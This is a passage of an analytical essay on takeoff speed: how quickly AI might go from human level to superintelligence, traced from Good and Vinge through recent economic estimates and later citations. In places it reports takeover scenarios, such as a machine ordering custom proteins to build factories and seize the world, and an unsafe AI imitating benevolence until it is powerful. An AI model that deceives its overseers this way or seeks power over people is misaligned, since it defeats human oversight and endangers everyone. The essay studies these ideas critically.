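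Yudkowsky explained the difference with the first man-made nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the total doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long because the reaction could not grow without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late, from the decay of other atoms. If the same multiplication had come from the immediate neutrons alone, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. The example shows why the return on each step does not determine how fast the process runs, though he did not offer it as evidence about AI.

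Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In the first, the returns are too low to sustain the process. In the second, they are just high enough, and AI speeds up growth as earlier technologies did. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted a world economy that doubles in a month to a year. In the third, the returns are high and the machine can reinvest them quickly, by rewriting its own software or getting hold of existing computers. Only the third outcome could be a hard takeoff, and Yudkowsky expected it.

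A machine trying to improve itself quickly would choose improvements by how soon they produce results. Yudkowsky compared an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by 0.1 per cent in an hour. If the machine could reinvest every hour, the second would grow more than 6,000-fold in a year. He therefore expected the machine to improve its software before building new chip factories, and he gave little weight to the 18-month doubling of computer speeds.

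His main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, we would expect the later step to have taken far longer. Natural selection also could not use the intelligence it produced to speed up its own work, while an AI could. This is a fair argument against steeply diminishing returns, but it can't show that a machine's redesign cycles would last hours, because it concerns the size of the gains, which took evolution millions of years.

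Yudkowsky did not claim to know how long a chain of redesigns would take. Once a machine had begun to improve itself without levelling off, he wrote, the period before superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He thought even a good formal model would probably answer only a few yes-or-no questions and would not give a rate. His analysis therefore allows for a hard takeoff but gives no reason to expect superintelligence within hours rather than years.

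Part of the period he described may also come before the transition from human-level AI begins, because he thought a machine far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine could start an explosion. He guessed that it would need less ability than a very fast copy of John von Neumann.

Yudkowsky also took physical delays seriously. Slow experiments and the need for new instruments might hold back a machine, as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile. He expected a superintelligent machine to get around most of these delays, for instance by ordering custom proteins from laboratories and using them to build tiny factories. Some laboratories needed 72 hours to deliver, and he joked that a machine might take over the world in four days and complain that it had spent 20,000 years, by its own clock, waiting for the proteins.

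## What could slow the process, and what AI research now shows

Whether a chain of redesigns could finish in hours depends on what gets in its way. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* recounts how Hanson tried to start a debate about this in 1998 by inviting 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, though Good did not, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, where enthusiasts for future technology met.

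### The 1998 symposium

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, commented that a simple resistive term makes any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term. A resistive term in a growth equation slows the growth, as air resistance slows a falling object. Benford had in mind glitches, power failures and the hostility of everybody left behind. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and wondered what form the resistance would take. But he doubted that the new beings would depend on other people for long, because they would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

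Benford was right about the mathematics, but this doesn't settle how long the transition would take. Air resistance keeps a skydiver from falling faster than about 200 kilometres an hour, but that is still fast. Similarly, if whatever slows AI progress became strong only when machines were far above human level, the transition could be over before anyone noticed it.

Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge seemed to combine: that change becomes extremely rapid, that superintelligence appears, and that nobody can predict what follows. One could accept the second and reject the other two. Bostrom doubted the third. Vinge replied that extremely rapid change was "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, and he supported the claim of rapid change mainly with his earlier comparison of natural selection, human thought and faster machines.

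Hanson himself objected that improvements get harder because designers make the easy ones first. A machine that has just become 1% smarter may therefore find the next 1% more difficult. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady pace. For decades computers had made chip designers far more capable without making chips improve any faster, because they had become harder to design.

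In a post to the list on 7 September, Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains got no faster, and then hardly sped up when computers got enormously faster. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still be doing too little of the world's thinking to make a difference, and that this could change within a few decades.

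The philosopher Max More accepted the prospect of human-level AI but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and haven't worked out how to raise it. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

Vinge answered that he had already given his reason for thinking the transition would be "superfast", and that he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. A few days later he told the list how he would bet, though he called such a bet really foolish. His first choice was a "very hard takeoff", with the intelligence spread over many small connected processors. His second was no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage complex software. He was using the term "hard takeoff" five years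 before he defined it in his notes, and he favoured one more openly than in those notes or his 2005 slides. He did not say how many hours it would take. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed and was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

### Diminishing returns to research

Hanson's objection has since gained a good deal of evidence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that research gets less productive in nearly every field because researchers find the easy ideas first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research productivity behind that trend fell eighteenfold. Thorstad expects machines to run into the same decline, since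 the problems would be just as difficult for a new kind of researcher.

The figure for chips weakens Good and Vinge's case less than it seems to. Forty-three years at that pace is about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. If the researchers themselves ran on the chips, as in Yudkowsky's example, each doubling would take 15% more work than the last, but they would work twice as fast, so it would take only 57% as long. If the first doubling took two years, even an endless series of them would finish in less than five.

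Drug research has no such feedback, because a better drug doesn't make a faster chemist. For AI, the question is whether ideas get harder to find more quickly than the machines get better at finding them. Falling productivity alone can't answer it. (The five years also assume that chip research is all thinking, which it certainly isn't.)

Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. How much diminishing returns would slow the transition therefore depends on how far above people a superintelligence has to be. Building a machine that outclasses the best living scientists might take a handful of new ideas or thousands.

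Thorstad also doubts Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so his success is weak evidence of what the hundredth redesign would achieve. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power was accompanied by roughly linear improvement. He notes that if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

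Part of this comes from the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published one in 2025. It measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. However, this measures useful work, and a model that can complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily understand more.

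Thorstad's critics have since defended more modest claims. *Rebooting the singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to support than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. A transition lasting hours is surely one of the extreme cases, but one lasting months might not be.

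### What faster thinking does not speed up

More's point about waiting for experiments applies especially to AI, because AI research uses so much computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for the final training of its models. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

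If a laboratory suddenly had a million machine researchers, they would all need chips for their experiments as well as chips to run on. How much this would slow them depends on whether thinking can replace experiments, since a researcher who thinks for longer may choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Economists have tried to measure this from how laboratories divide their spending between staff and computing as prices change, but according to Cunningham and colleagues the results were inconclusive.

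It also matters how much the millionth copy of an AI adds. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a reader objected that new employees bring new ideas and training, while copies of an AI are all identical. One of the paper's authors replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less talented people. The reader answered that a company staffed entirely by such copies would share all the engineer's blind spots. Both are probably right, since copies of the best engineer would add a lot at first, but less once they all kept trying the same things.

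Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, answer the objection about experiments and training. Better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so each could get shorter as the algorithms improve. This is a good reply, but the efficiency gains take time. If training a new model takes three months, a laboratory would need algorithms about 22 times as efficient to do it in 100 hours on the same chips. That would take 2.8 years if efficiency triples every year, or 16 months if it grows tenfold every year. The laboratory would also have to use the entire gain to train the same model faster, leaving none for training a better one.

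Machines could improve themselves in several ways, some much quicker than others. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists new methods of making chips, new chip designs, more efficient training, adjustments to a model's own parameters, and changes to its harness, the software through which it uses tools. A machine could rewrite its harness in an afternoon, but Ord notes that many of these self-improvement loops may take months or years. New chips need factories and, Thorstad adds, mines, machinery and power supplies.

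For a hard takeoff, the quick methods would have to be enough by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why they might not be. First, software may have little room to improve. If a program already gets half the possible performance out of its chips, no amount of intelligence can more than double that performance. Second, improving one part of a system has a limited effect on the whole. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them need almost none, the system becomes only about twice as efficient. The researchers expect such gains to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other parts too.

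Model release dates give a rough idea of how long a cycle takes with people still involved. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later, and GPT-6 by September 2026, at most 13 months after that. The interval more than halved, but two intervals are too few to establish a trend. Companies also choose which models get a new number, and OpenAI released several improved models between these.

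### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and reply that there might not be one if ideas get harder to find or something slows the loop. They then try to measure the loop, which requires knowing, among other things, the return to research. This is how much more efficient AI becomes when laboratories put more effort into improving it. If the return is 1, tripling the effort triples AI's efficiency.

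According to their figures, staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If staff account for a third of the cost of research and chips for the rest, total effort has roughly tripled every year. The return on that effort depends on how fast efficiency has been rising, and estimates of that differ widely.

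| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole process | 2.1 |

If machines did all the research, and doubling their efficiency doubled the amount of research done, progress would accelerate by itself at any return above 1 and fade at any return below 1. Some of the estimates are above 1 and others below. This calculation ignores the shortage of chips for experiments, which would make acceleration harder, and any gain from better ideas rather than more research.

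Cunningham and colleagues make their own estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From what engineers report about how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. (A coding agent is a model that writes and runs programs with little supervision.)

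On these figures, the feedback is about 60% as strong as it needs to be for progress to accelerate on its own. A gain in efficiency would lead to a second gain 0.6 times as large as the first, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the first gain. AI would be speeding up its own development considerably, but progress would still depend on companies adding chips and people. The authors stress that the data are poor and that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

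Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them are weak evidence. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them, though it is no guide to how much AI tools help now, because the tools have improved greatly since then.

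Companies could supply much better evidence. They already use AI to write code for new systems and to run experiments, but they don't publish enough to show how much of the research it does. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report, among other things, the share of technical advances that AI produces. The authors found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems that do research.

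Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how fast AI would improve through better software alone once it could do all the research. They measure gains in years of progress at recent rates, and think there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These estimates depend on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, the return to research, how far software is from its limits, and how much researchers get in one another's way. Davidson and Houlden discuss the evidence for each factor, but their probabilities are still guesses.

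Ten years of progress in one year is very fast, but still far slower than a hard takeoff. At ten times the recent pace, 100 hours would produce about six weeks of progress. The pace would probably vary during the year, so the fastest 100 hours might produce several times as much. Machines could go from human level to superintelligence in those hours only if the same advance would take just months at the recent pace.

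### Uneven abilities

Good and Vinge wrote as if a machine's intelligence were one quantity that passes the human level at a particular moment. But AI's abilities have arrived very unevenly, so there may be no such moment. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Machines might improve rapidly at work that a computer can check quickly, such as mathematics, programming and the tuning of algorithms, but slowly at work where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one.

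Uneven abilities can make the transition very short even if the machine improves slowly. A machine reaches human level across the board only when its worst ability matches a capable person's. By then it may have been far better than anyone at most other things for years, so fixing its last weakness could bring human-level AI and superintelligence in the same week. A machine could even become a superintelligence before it reaches human level across the board, because a superintelligence has to surpass the best people at nearly every task, but not all of them.

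Vinge's "shortly thereafter" would then be true, but not in the way he meant. People would have lived for years with machines that were brilliant at some things and poor at others, and the final week might hardly change anything. The most common fear about a short transition is a sudden increase in what machines can do, and timing particular abilities is a better test for that.

### How long machines have taken to cross the human range

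Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner level to a level no person could match, and Go programs took roughly three decades. The final stage was faster in Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

The field took fifty years to cross the same range, but single programs have done it in hours. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, began with only the rules of chess and random moves. By playing against itself, it overtook Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person, in about four hours.

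AlphaZero's training in chess is the best example of a machine passing through the human range at Vinge's speed. This was possible because a computer can play a complete game of chess in a moment and determine the winner with certainty, which makes chess the kind of fast simulation Vinge had in mind. But people had spent years working out how to build such a learner, and DeepMind used thousands of specialised processors to train it. AlphaZero improved its play within a design it could not change, and it never designed a successor. Most research has no simulator that gives the right answer at once, and testing a new idea about how to train a model still requires a training run.

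Mathematics is closer to general intellectual work. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test by the research group Epoch AI, contains the test's hardest, research-level problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the news outlet QbitAI. That rise took fourteen months, which is remarkably quick for a subject in which people need many years of training. But fourteen months is about 10,000 hours, roughly a hundred times as long as the transition in Vinge's 2005 talk.

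The test doesn't measure the whole human range. A model that solved 5% of these problems was already ahead of nearly everyone in the world. One that solves nearly all of them could be slightly better than the best mathematicians or vastly better, and the test can't distinguish the two because scores stop at 100%. People were also still doing much of the work of improving the models during those 14 months, so machines working alone might take less time to make the same progress.

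Mathematics also suits AI because computers can check many answers automatically, which lets models practise on a huge number of problems. Success there is therefore weak evidence that a machine could manage a hospital or run a long biological experiment equally soon. But the mathematics needed for AI research is closer to FrontierMath than to hospital management, so a machine might become very good at improving AI while remaining mediocre at much else.

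### Whether there have been warning signs

Vinge wrote in 2005 that a hard takeoff might come "without obvious precursors". In the 1998 discussion, though, he had named several signs. He thought the Singularity was probably on its way if engineers began to build very large systems by unpredictable, biological methods instead of ordinary software engineering. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years animals might be the best comparison for the most powerful systems. This was a good guess, since neural networks, which are biological in this sense, began to take over image recognition in 2012, 14 years later.

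A second sign was that the most effective research groups would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. This had not happened by 2025, when the leading laboratories were still doubling or tripling their staff every year. Vinge also suggested watching for lasting unemployment caused by technology, as opposed to jobs moving from one industry to another. The two are hard to tell apart early on, because both begin with people losing their jobs.

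The public has seen many precursors to human-level AI as models have improved, and by 2026 economists were publishing estimates of the feedback that Good had described. People would hardly be surprised now if a sudden transition happened, though its speed could still surprise them.

Early signs of an acceleration would mostly appear inside companies. A company can use a new model for months before releasing it, so outsiders who see only released models would learn of an acceleration late. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that governments' first priority should be to find out how far the leading companies have automated their research. Eth and Davidson also recommend monitoring, and they want companies to have strong technical safeguards in place before automating that research.

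If the feedback keeps strengthening gradually, it will pass the threshold without an abrupt change. Progress would accelerate only slightly at first, and a company measuring it would have time to notice. A hard takeoff would need the feedback to go from too weak to extremely strong within days. This could happen if people were the last thing slowing the research and machines replaced them all at once, provided the machines could then make large improvements without waiting for new chips or long training runs.

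## How later writers used the two claims

Since about 2000, writers on the dangers of AI have regularly cited Good's 1965 paragraph and Vinge's 1993 essay as the source of the idea that superintelligence would follow quickly on human-level AI. Several specified a speed that the text they cited doesn't give. Some also omitted Good's condition that the machine be docile, and most omitted his reference to the lecture in which he explained why he expected a short transition.

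### Bostrom's days, weeks and hours

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) suggested that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. He thought reaching human-level AI was much harder than going on from there, so the last stage could be quick. This resembles Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would cost only twice as much as a human-level one. Neither argument shows that the last stage would be quick, because an easy step can still be slow. Bostrom concluded that designers must give a superintelligence human-friendly motives from the beginning, since it might become too powerful for anyone to stop.

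In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the website Edge's question about what would change everything, Bostrom (2009) described a scenario in which radical superintelligence arrives after "weeks, hours". An easily modified "seed AI" makes a smarter version of itself, which does the same again, and each cycle is faster than the last. He gave no calculation for this timescale. He noted that an artificial neuron can work a million times as fast as a biological one, and that a machine can pass all its knowledge to its copies, but he used these facts to explain why superintelligence was possible at all. He presented this as only one type of scenario and also allowed for a more gradual transition.

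The same answer calls superintelligence the last invention that "biological man" would ever need to make. This repeats Good's line almost word for word but omits his name and his condition.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* quotes Good's paragraph with the condition intact and replaces the single figure with three categories. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories fill most of the gap Vinge left between hard and soft takeoffs, though they omit weeks, which Bostrom had mentioned in 2009. Bostrom also proposes that intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort put into improving the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. The formula gives no duration without numbers for both quantities.

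*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a two-part essay on the blog Wait But Why, retold these ideas for a general audience. In the first part, Urban imagined a machine that reaches the level of a four-year-old child, solves the deepest problem in physics within an hour, and 90 minutes later is 170,000 times as intelligent as a person. In the second part, he reported a survey that Bostrom had helped to run. The experts' median estimate was a 10% chance of getting from human-level AI to superintelligence within two years and a 75% chance within thirty years. Urban guessed that a typical expert would have said about twenty years, far longer than the two and a half hours in his story.

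Critics noticed how much depended on how fast machines would improve themselves. *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski published on Idle Words, compares Bostrom's runaway machine to the worry in 1945 that the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists could work out that it wouldn't, because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for machines that improve themselves, so neither Bostrom nor his critics could settle the matter with a calculation.

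### Good and Vinge at the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first he tried to keep Good's and Vinge's ideas separate. In an essay that MIRI (2007) published on its blog, he divided ideas about the Singularity into three schools and complained that people kept mashing them into "Singularity paste".

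Yudkowsky put Vinge in the Event Horizon school, whose boldest claim is that people cannot predict what a mind smarter than their own will do, just as they cannot predict a chess program's moves unless they play as well as it does. He put Good and himself in the Intelligence Explosion school, whose boldest claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that progress goes "FOOM" and runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The third school, Accelerating Change, expects technology to follow smooth curves that people can extrapolate, and Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as an advocate.

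The division is useful, but it overstates Good's contribution on speed and understates Vinge's. Good's 1965 paragraph does not mention the pace of transistors. Vinge's 1993 essay combined fast machines with the feedback Good described, so Vinge belongs in both schools.

Nine months later Zorpette (2008), in *Waiting for the Rapture*, introduced the issue of *IEEE Spectrum* that contained Vinge's essay. He described superintelligent machines producing smarter offspring, with each generation taking "weeks or days". That is the length of one redesign cycle, though readers could easily mistake it for the length of the whole transition. Ten cycles of a week each take more than two months. Zorpette's sequence of machines also starts with one that is already more intelligent than people. In the same issue, the science writer John Horgan reported that Vinge expected the Singularity no later than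 2030, but Vinge had said only that he would be surprised by a later date.

By 2010 Yudkowsky was combining the two claims himself. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) credited Good's 1965 paper with the idea that machines would improve themselves, "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind". Good had written that human intelligence would be left far behind, but he had not included the word "quickly". They then cited Vinge and treated the Singularity as a later name for the same idea.

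Their own argument about speed is more careful. They noted that better AI makes further research easier, but that the easiest improvements run out first. They expected the first effect to outweigh the second, partly because there might be a glut of hardware by the time anyone had the software, and because humans are only the first species clever enough to build a civilisation, and possibly the least clever that could. A machine might then reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures. This argument compares two durations without estimating either, so even a ten-year transition would be too fast if the safety measures took twenty years.

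Salamon and Bostrom (2011) made a less visible change in *The Intelligence Explosion*. They defined Good's term as a chain of events by which "human-comparable" AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Good's original claim started from ultraintelligence and did not include "fairly rapidly". Their definition turns it into a claim about the transition time but still attributes it to him. His 1959 lecture would have been a better source for that claim.

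In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that if people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. This claim includes no estimate of how long that would take. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, published the same year, Muehlhauser and Helm cited Good's 1959 lecture and his 1965 and 1970 papers to support the idea that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for people to stop. They did not use Good's argument about critical size.

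### Good's paragraph cut short

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* introduces the subject by quoting Good's paragraph, but puts a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make", where Good had a comma, and leaves out his condition that the machine be docile. The FAQ then describes, in its own words, a machine that "quickly" becomes vastly more intelligent than the smartest person.

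Much of MIRI's FAQ is about the danger, so MIRI can't have wanted to hide it. One answer explains that anyone who tries to restrain a superintelligence is pitting human design skills against those of a better designer. This is a good reason to doubt that Good's condition would ever hold, so it is strange that the FAQ leaves the condition out instead of quoting it and replying.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same shortened paragraph in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. It appears as an epigraph to "From AGI to Superintelligence", with the full stop in the same place.

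Both versions also omit Good's references, as Vinge's quotation did in 1993. The missing reference to the 1959 lecture matters more for the question of speed than the missing condition, whose absence changes how safe the last invention sounds.

jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, remarked that he had only ever seen the paper cited for this one paragraph, and so spent a morning reading the whole of it. His quotation keeps the condition and has three dots where the references stood.

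### "Survival" and "extinction"

The documentary film-maker James Barrat travelled to Virginia to ask Good's friends what he had meant. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat pointed out that people almost always leave out the condition about docility and the paper's opening sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early. Without them, he argued, readers miss both why Good wanted the machine and how clearly he saw that it could go wrong. But Barrat also added a claim about speed when he described the explosion as "a rapid increase in intelligence".

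Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She then found support for this in a biography that Good wrote in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for one. He wrote it in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. In it he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

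This is fairly good evidence of what Good thought in 1998, because he was describing his own opinion and Pendleton remembered the change before she looked for the paper. But Good never published the note, and most readers know it only through Barrat's transcription. Barrat makes some mistakes elsewhere, such as placing Good in "Hut 18" at Bletchley Park instead of Hut 8, and dating IBM's interest in his views on the perceptron to 1960, more than a year after Good had lectured there on the subject. "Suspects" is also a mild word, and Good probably chose it carefully, since he spent his career working on degrees of belief. The 2005 report under his name still opens with the original sentence, which leaves some doubt about how settled the change was, although he may have been reusing old text.

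In the quoted passage, Good changed his mind about the outcome but didn't mention the speed. Competition between countries could lead people to give up control whether the process took fifty years or a week. A writer who cites the note as Good's final word on a sudden takeoff misreads it.

### From hours to months

Aschenbrenner added a time estimate to the shortened paragraph and, unlike Bostrom in 2009, showed how he got it. He estimated that once AI could do the work of AI researchers, a company could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million of them, and soon run them at ten or even a hundred times human speed. People had been making algorithms a little more than three times as efficient every year, or 100,000 times as efficient over a decade. He thought the automated researchers could make that decade of progress in a year or less, and that AI might therefore go from human level to superintelligence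 in under a year.

Aschenbrenner estimated that a million times the research effort would make research only ten times as fast, because the researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. For that reason he did not expect an "overnight" explosion. If effort and pace followed a simple power law, his figures would mean that ten times the effort makes research about one and a half times as fast. Fitting a decade of research into Vinge's 100 hours would then require some 450 quadrillion times the effort. Aschenbrenner called his tenfold speed-up conservative, but it would have to be too low by a factor of nearly 90 to give a hard takeoff.

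He also passed on an objection from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already research machine learning, so if extra researchers are so valuable, why do these academics contribute so little to progress at the leading companies? That may be because they lack the companies' chips, but the automated researchers would be short of chips too.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a similar story month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain has automated most of its research by the middle of 2027, is progressing ten times as fast as before, and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. That takes about six months, but the starting point is a machine that is good at AI research, which is a narrower achievement than human-level AI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) compares the reasoning to Good's and to a rocket that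 launches another rocket. *AI 2027* does resemble Good's argument, but it describes the intermediate machines and dates them, which makes it much easier to prove wrong.

By 2026, people at the AI companies were themselves citing Good. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, cites his paper for the old idea that machines would design their own successors. It defines an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into "months or less". This is a rate of progress, so working out the transition time also requires knowing how many years of ordinary progress separate human-level AI from superintelligence. The paper estimates that if the historical returns to research held up and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation, so that a year's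 worth of progress would take about five weeks.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list Good among the sources of fast-takeoff scenarios. They leave open whether the world faces explosive change over months or slow shifts over decades. They require a superintelligence to outperform large organisations of people, a higher bar than outperforming the best individuals. They suspect that the future may bring a series of large changes across many areas of science and technology, rather than one great step when AI reaches human level.

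By their conservative estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold every year, so it halves every six months. If an ultraintelligent machine costs double what a human-level one does, as Good guessed, a company on a fixed budget would wait about six months for it, compared with two years at the older pace of hardware progress.

Later writers also still use Vinge's vocabulary, but with less attention to what he meant by it. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". Eighteen months later, no machine surpassed the best people at nearly every intellectual task, so this was not a hard takeoff. The paper also names Vinge's 1983 column as the true origin of the warning that AI could cause human extinction. The sentences it quotes from the column don't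 mention extinction, and Good had raised the possibility 24 years earlier.

| Text | Taken from Good or Vinge | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | The word "singularity" | Days rather than years |
| Bostrom, 2009 | The "last invention" line, unattributed and without its condition | "Weeks, hours" |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | A summary of the 1965 paragraph | "Quickly" |
| Salamon and Bostrom, 2011 | The term "intelligence explosion" | "Fairly rapidly" |
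| MIRI, FAQ | The 1965 paragraph without its condition | "Quickly" |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | The 1965 paragraph without its condition | Perhaps less than a year |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A similar argument | About six months |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | A citation of the 1965 paper | Months or decades, left open |

The best-known estimates of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence have lengthened, from hours and days before 2010 to months and years since 2024. These estimates came from different forecasters, not from one group revising its own. Solomonoff in 1985 and Chalmers in 2010 had already accepted decades, and "months or less" could still mean a week.

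The reasons behind the estimates have changed more clearly than the estimates themselves. The seed AI that Bostrom described in 2009 could easily rewrite itself, and Yudkowsky and colleagues expected it to have plenty of spare hardware to run on. Under those assumptions, almost nothing would delay superintelligence. The systems that companies built are enormous neural networks, which take months to train on chips that are in high demand. Recent writers therefore begin with the number of chips, the length of training runs and the measured gains in efficiency. They still have to extrapolate far beyond the data, but readers can check their inputs, which was not possible with an estimate of "weeks, hours".

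### One chance or many corrections

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that nobody will get to learn from failure with superintelligence, as engineers usually do when they study a collapsed bridge and build the next one differently. They say that people can test a machine and repair its faults while it is too weak to overpower humanity, but once it is strong enough, a serious fault in its aims kills everyone. The methods people worked out on weak machines therefore have to succeed the first time they are used on a strong one.

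A near-instant transition makes this argument stronger, because people would have no machines of intermediate ability to learn from. But the argument can hold without one, because even if progress takes twenty years, some machine will be the first that could win a fight with humanity. The twenty years help if the last harmless machines are similar enough to the first dangerous one for the lessons to carry over. They help much less if a machine behaves well only because it is still weak. Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful. In that case, successful tests would increase people's confidence without making them safer.

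In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that change will be fast, but reject the idea that everything depends on aligning one machine. They list other dangers, including new weapons and a seizure of power by whoever controls the superintelligence. They think human institutions work so slowly that even an accelerated decade would be too short for "slow trial and error". A takeoff that is soft by Vinge's standards could therefore still be too fast for a parliament to manage.

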